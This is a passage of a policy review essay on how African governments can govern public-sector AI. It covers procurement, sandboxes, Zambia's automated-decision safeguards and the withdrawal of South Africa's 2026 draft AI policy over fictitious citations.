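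GovChat fits much of this analysis. SASSA had the authority to run a grant application system but accepted a free one without a tender, and so missed a chance to negotiate what the company could do with the data. The competition authorities, which kept the service on WhatsApp during an emergency, are a good example of capacity outside the usual digital departments. But their process was so slow that the company collapsed before the main hearing. An expert regulator is therefore not enough if the firms it protects cannot survive the wait.

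Plantinga based the draft on policy documents and other people's policy analysis. Its description of "low capacity" is an informed judgement, unsupported by a measure such as how long departments take to award a software contract. The draft predates the chapter by several years, so the chapter may not include all of its details.

### A review centred on adoption

Baloyi, Meyer and Rossouw (2025), in *A critical review of the enablers and constraints of artificial intelligence*, cover similar ground from the viewpoint of managers who want to introduce AI. They searched a research database for work from 2022 to 2025, found 830 records, and ended with 43 sources, mostly journal articles. They grouped their findings into opportunities and threats, ethical issues, and policies and strategies.

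Like the HSRC researchers, they list limited skills, weak transparency, unclear accountability and threats to privacy as constraints. They add job losses and the lack of an innovative culture. They recommend training, stronger legal protection for data, and ring-fenced funding, which a department may spend only on AI and related projects. They cite Plantinga's digital discretion paper for several of these points, including the need for such funding.

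Baloyi and colleagues treat a shortage of skills mainly as an obstacle to adoption, while Plantinga thinks officials also need skills to question a system, explain it and sometimes refuse it. A training course designed to increase adoption might teach staff to use a chatbot without teaching them to check its answers.

Baloyi and colleagues are also more optimistic than their evidence allows. They write that a biometric identification system at Home Affairs and a chatbot at the revenue service are significantly improving services, but they give no figures from before and after the systems were introduced. They place some hope in the 2024 national AI policy framework, although the minister has since withdrawn the draft policy that followed it. Their call for ring-fenced money is reasonable, and GovChat might have lasted longer if a department had been paying for it. But a department that has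 a budget and no one who can write a sound contract could spend the money on a system it cannot check or maintain.

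## Policy and law in twelve countries: what governments can already use

Some African governments have already tried to improve how officials buy and manage digital systems, and many have laws that apply when a computer makes a decision about a person. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*, Plantinga and five co-authors looked for such rules because they worried that governments would overlook them when writing new AI policies.

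The researchers took their categories from UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which all 193 member states signed in November 2021. It is voluntary, but UNESCO intends it to influence national law. They searched national documents for words related to algorithms, automation and intelligence, then read the relevant documents more closely. They concentrated on national strategies, human dignity and autonomy, and sectors such as finance, the environment and the public service, but left out health.

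The countries were Benin, Botswana, Egypt, Kenya, Malawi, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Rwanda, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Most of the documents date from 2018 to 2023, though the researchers kept influential older ones, such as constitutions. They excluded case law and evidence on implementation, so their findings show which rules exist but not whether anyone follows them. A keyword search can also miss older laws that apply to software without mentioning it, and the researchers probably found only some of these through closer reading.

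### AI exceptionalism

AI exceptionalism is the view that AI is so unlike earlier technology that it needs its own laws and institutions. Plantinga and colleagues don't reject this view completely. They say it is hard to know how much of it is justified, and consider a "moderate" version, a term they take from the legal scholar Ryan Calo. But they want governments to find out what they already have before deciding what to add.

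One harm they expect is duplication. Suppose an online shopper thinks a website's algorithm overcharged her. Depending on the country, her complaint might fall under the technology, data protection, competition or consumer protection regulator. A new AI authority would add a fifth possibility, and all five would need staff who understand algorithms. Namibia's government has planned a simpler arrangement for consumer protection generally, in which existing sector regulators enforce the rules with support from one central office.

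The researchers also fear that a small elite will dominate policy and that officials will depend even more on consultants. If ministers believe that only specialists can understand AI, they may overlook an official who has handled data protection complaints for ten years. The consultants eventually leave, and the ministry becomes more dependent on outside knowledge because nobody there can check their work. Governments also lose knowledge when officials change jobs or elections reshuffle committees.

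These harms are plausible, but they are predictions the researchers drew from other literature. Comparing documents could show that two agencies had the same job on paper, but not that the overlap wasted money or that consultants had written a strategy.

Their alternative is policy learning, which means using experience from earlier policies, other sectors or other countries to shape new policy.

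### Buying, training and supervision

The Digital Malawi Project, financed by the World Bank, is a useful example of how to buy technology. It has to follow Malawi's laws on procurement and public–private partnerships as well as the bank's own procurement rules. Its website regularly posts updates on bids and contract awards, and the public can raise concerns through a complaints procedure. Plantinga and colleagues consider this relatively transparent.

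Malawi's government also acknowledged in its digital strategy that departments need people who can manage suppliers and contracts, check quality and enforce agreed service levels. Mozambique's government recognised that officials need guidelines for buying IT. Malawi's published contract awards are better evidence of capability than either government's plans, because acknowledging a need doesn't show that it has been met.

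Much of this experience would also apply to AI. A contract manager who already insists that a department can move its data to another supplier can insist on the same when she buys a machine-learning model. She would also need some new clauses, such as one on who pays to retrain the model if its predictions get worse.

Rwanda's government plans to train civil servants who make policy or regulations, those who will use AI and those likely to buy it. It also plans to introduce procurement guidelines and have staff within ministries who are responsible for AI ethics. Training the buyers is sensible because governments usually sign contracts before users are trained.

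Egypt and Kenya rely more on central control. Under Egypt's Charter for Responsible AI, the communications ministry should commission and supervise government AI projects and report on them to the National AI Council. This could make good use of a few experts, but the ministry has an interest in finding that its own projects went well. Kenya's 2023 government IT standards instead set requirements that AI systems in public bodies must meet, including alignment with international standards. This leaves individual departments more room, but someone has to check that they comply.

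### How sandboxes and partnerships can hide decisions

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which a company tests a product before the full rules apply to it. Malawi's central bank hosts one for financial services, and Benin's government wants a controlled environment for developing AI. UNESCO encourages sandboxes as a way to speed up lawmaking and test rules safely before governments adopt them.

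But often only the regulator and the company take part. When a company tests software that scores loan applicants, for example, the regulator might agree to tolerate it wrongly refusing one good borrower in ten. This decision affects the public, yet the borrowers may never hear of it. A test of one product also gives little warning of wider effects, such as the same person being refused everywhere because every bank has bought similar software.

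Pilots and public–private partnerships can cause the same problems, especially when the technology is proprietary, the terms are confidential and the safeguards are weak. Plantinga and colleagues warn of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and of lock-in to one company's way of doing business.

Lock-in can happen without any dishonesty. In a hypothetical case, a municipality accepts a free one-year pilot of software that ranks housing applications. By the end of the year, its records are in the supplier's format and its staff know only that system. A rival's product costs R500,000 less a year, but converting the records and retraining staff would cost R3 million. The municipality would need six years to recover the money, so it stays with the original supplier. It could have avoided much of this by requiring a standard data format before the pilot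 began.

The researchers say sandboxes need disclosure rules and a broader group of participants. They took these points from other studies and did not examine any sandbox's records. They list the effectiveness of sandboxes in Africa as a subject for further research.

### A refusal under Zambia's data protection law

In an illustrative case, a Zambian farmer applies to a public scheme for subsidised fertiliser. A computer checks the land register, finds no plot in his name and refuses him. He farms his late father's land, which the family never re-registered.

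Zambia's Data Protection Act restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similar effects. Whoever controls the data must provide safeguards, including a right to human intervention. A farmer refused by an automated system can therefore ask for an official, explain whose land it is and contest the refusal. The official can consider evidence that the system had no field for, such as a letter from the village headman.

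This right gives the farmer a hearing but does not guarantee him fertiliser. The passage that Plantinga and colleagues quote does not oblige the ministry to change the rule for other farmers in the same position.

If the computer only recommends a refusal and an official clicks "confirm", the ministry can argue that a person made the decision, so it did not rest solely on automated processing. If a court agrees, the farmer loses this right to human intervention, though he may still have an ordinary right of appeal. But an official who confirms 240 recommendations in an eight-hour day has only two minutes for each, which is not long enough to find out about a dead father's land. The review covers no case law, so it can't show how Zambian courts would treat such a case.

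An agency could test whether its officials are really deciding by inserting some files with deliberately wrong recommendations and seeing how many the officials catch. Counting how often they disagree with the software would not be enough, because the software may usually be right.

The protection also applies only to personal data and to decisions. If a model used rainfall and road maps to choose which districts get a fertiliser depot, a farmer in a district without one probably couldn't rely on the protection.

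South Africa's law on administrative justice would help in some of these cases, because it entitles people to written reasons when an administrative action has adversely affected their rights. Unlike the Zambian safeguard, this right does not depend on the decision being solely automated, so a department would have to explain a refusal even if an official had clicked "confirm". "The land register shows no plot in your name" would be a much better explanation than "the computer recommended it", because the applicant would know what to correct. But a department may not know the reasons if it has bought a model that nobody there understands.

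Access to information laws could help applicants find out what data an agency used. Namibia's National Assembly passed such a bill in 2022. Plantinga and colleagues note that these laws are hard to implement, partly because they conflict with secrecy laws and partly because officials have to classify records before releasing them.

Under Botswana's 2014 law on electronic transactions, a business that uses an automated system to deal with consumers online is accountable for what the system sends, unless someone proves that the system did not properly execute its programming. This rule may work well for machine learning, because a model can execute its programming properly and still wrongly refuse someone, so its owner would have trouble using the exception. However, the rule is meant to protect consumers and may not help someone whom a government department has refused.

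### What banks and air-quality regulators know about models

Banks have managed the risks of statistical models for years. In model risk management, a bank typically keeps a list of its models, has people who did not build a model test it, and checks whether its predictions remain accurate. Plantinga and colleagues say that many African banks have an established capability to do this, partly because of international rules that followed the financial crisis. A grants agency could also have people who did not build a model test it, without waiting for an AI law.

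In credit, too, it can be hard to say who made a decision. South Africa's banking association acknowledges in its data protection code that its members use automated decision-making to profile customers, and it makes commitments on transparency and complaints. The credit bureaus, which supply information about borrowers, state in their own code that they "do not provide decisions or even the basis for a decision on credit". Someone refused credit because of a bad record may not be convinced. Governments that buy risk scores from private companies should specify in the contract who makes the decision, because otherwise the agency and the supplier may each say the other did.

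Officials who regulate air quality already use models' predictions in public decisions. Before a factory opens, a dispersion model can estimate where the smoke from its chimney will go. A South African code of practice gives guidance on approved models and requires applicants to provide enough information for authorities to make a decision. The wider rules on environmental impact assessment require openness about methods and let affected people object.

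AI regulators could borrow most of this procedure, but they would find it harder to check the results, because no instrument measures who deserves a grant. For pollution, an inspector can put a monitor downwind of the chimney and compare the reading with the prediction. Approved methods can also be poor; for example, researchers working on French-speaking African countries identified biases in two popular tools for environmental assessment.

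Plantinga and colleagues also suggest learning from Namibia's conservancies, where a committee helps local people know their rights and benefit from wildlife and other resources. A similar committee could negotiate with technology companies over a community's data. Its members would need technical advice, though, because data is easy to copy and can be taken without the community noticing.

### The case for new laws and faster adoption

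The farmer's case is one of the better arguments for a dedicated AI law, since data protection law may not cover an official who merely confirms a recommendation. A government could close that gap by amending a few words in the existing act. But if it also wants compulsory tests for bias, rules for chatbots and compensation for harm, passing a single new law may be quicker than amending five existing ones. Neither approach will help much where the existing regulator has too few staff to investigate complaints.

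By contrast, Chimboza and Waita (2025) argue in *Governing in the Age of AI* that "incremental reform is no longer sufficient" and that inaction is a greater financial risk to African governments than the cost of AI. Writing for the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation that advises governments, they call for rapid deployment of AI in priority sectors while governments build skills, infrastructure and ethical oversight. Their recommendations include a National AI Council, a National Data Office, AI units in key ministries, sandboxes and public–private partnerships.

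They are right that people suffer from delay. They describe South African outpatients who wait two to four hours, and some who wait all day and go home without care. Better-harmonised regulations would do little for these patients. But one of their most impressive examples is Rwanda's Irembo platform, which offers over 100 government services and, by their account, has cut processing times by 80%. As they acknowledge, Irembo achieved this without AI, so it is much stronger evidence for well-run digital services than for hurrying into AI.

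Chimboza and Waita accept that some countries will need a phased approach, and Plantinga and colleagues also want better skills and data governance. They disagree mainly about how much governments should build from scratch. Chimboza and Waita list fragmented institutions among the main causes of poor government. A new council with real authority over ministries might reduce the fragmentation, but one without that authority would add another body to coordinate.

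### South Africa's draft AI policy as a test

South Africa's government chose to build a great deal anew. In the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), which appeared on 10 April, officials wrote that the country lacked dedicated law and institutional capacity for risks such as algorithmic bias. They proposed seven new bodies:

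- a National AI Commission or Office to coordinate policy
- an AI Ethics Board
- an AI Regulatory Authority to audit and certify systems
- an AI Ombudsperson Office to hear challenges to AI-driven decisions
- an AI Insurance Superfund to compensate people when liability is hard to determine
- a National AI Safety Institute
- an AI-powered centre to monitor service delivery

Several of these bodies would have had overlapping roles. The Ethics Board and the existing Human Rights Commission would both have dealt with bias, as would the communications regulator within its own industry, while the Regulatory Authority would have audited systems for fairness. This looks very much like the duplication that Plantinga and colleagues had warned about in 2024.

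The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies still gave existing institutions a role. It left regulators responsible for their own areas, proposed a forum to coordinate them and suggested that the Commission could house some of the new bodies. The ombudsperson might also have let people challenge refusals that the word "solely" leaves out, if "AI-driven" included decisions that officials base on a program's output.

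The draft lasted sixteen days. News24 discovered that some of the academic journals in the draft's references were "completely fictitious", according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The minister, Solly Malatsi, announced on 26 April that he was withdrawing it. He thought someone had most likely included AI-generated citations without checking them, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The formal withdrawal followed in June. By then the department had counted as many as six invented references and suspended two officials while it investigated.

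Officials blamed undeclared AI use, weak verification and gaps in the department's own capability, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. One official traced the references to a Chilean document that staff had translated from Spanish, but would not confirm that the fictitious ones came from it. Malatsi later said that his side had given "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft onward, Schutters reports.

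Anyone can check in a few minutes whether a cited article exists, and governments need no new law to make officials do it. A department that struggles with this would also struggle to set up seven institutions. The episode therefore supports the argument for strengthening basic skills first, although a bad reference list doesn't prove that the institutions were a bad idea.

Malatsi appointed seven experts to review the draft, including Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa, which received the grant for the twelve-country review. According to ITWeb, the panel can only advise, and its tasks include assessing whether the draft's evidence was adequate. The department at first aimed to publish a new version for comment in January 2027 (Reuters, *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal*, 2026). Van Rooyen (2026) gives a later timetable in *South Africa's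 AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, with the redraft due to go to Cabinet by March 2027 and public comment only after that.

Some MPs want to go further than a policy. According to the IPU, the international organisation of parliaments, their communications committee concluded that Parliament had not designed existing laws, including POPIA and the Cybercrimes Act, with AI in mind. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *Parly chairperson touts 'adaptive' regulatory regime* that the committee's chairperson, Khusela Sangoni-Diko, rejects the idea that governance holds back innovation. In November the committee considered a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. At the same time, the officials rewriting the policy told MPs they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026).

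An AI Act is probably some way off. Legalbrief's *SA drafts policy to regulate AI use* (2026) reports that in January Malatsi could give no date for an AI bill, and he has since had to start the policy again. Until an act is passed, South Africans will have to rely on POPIA, the right to written reasons and other existing laws. If MPs do write an AI Act, they should take particular care over which decisions it covers, because an act that covered only fully automated decisions would not help an applicant whose official had clicked "confirm".
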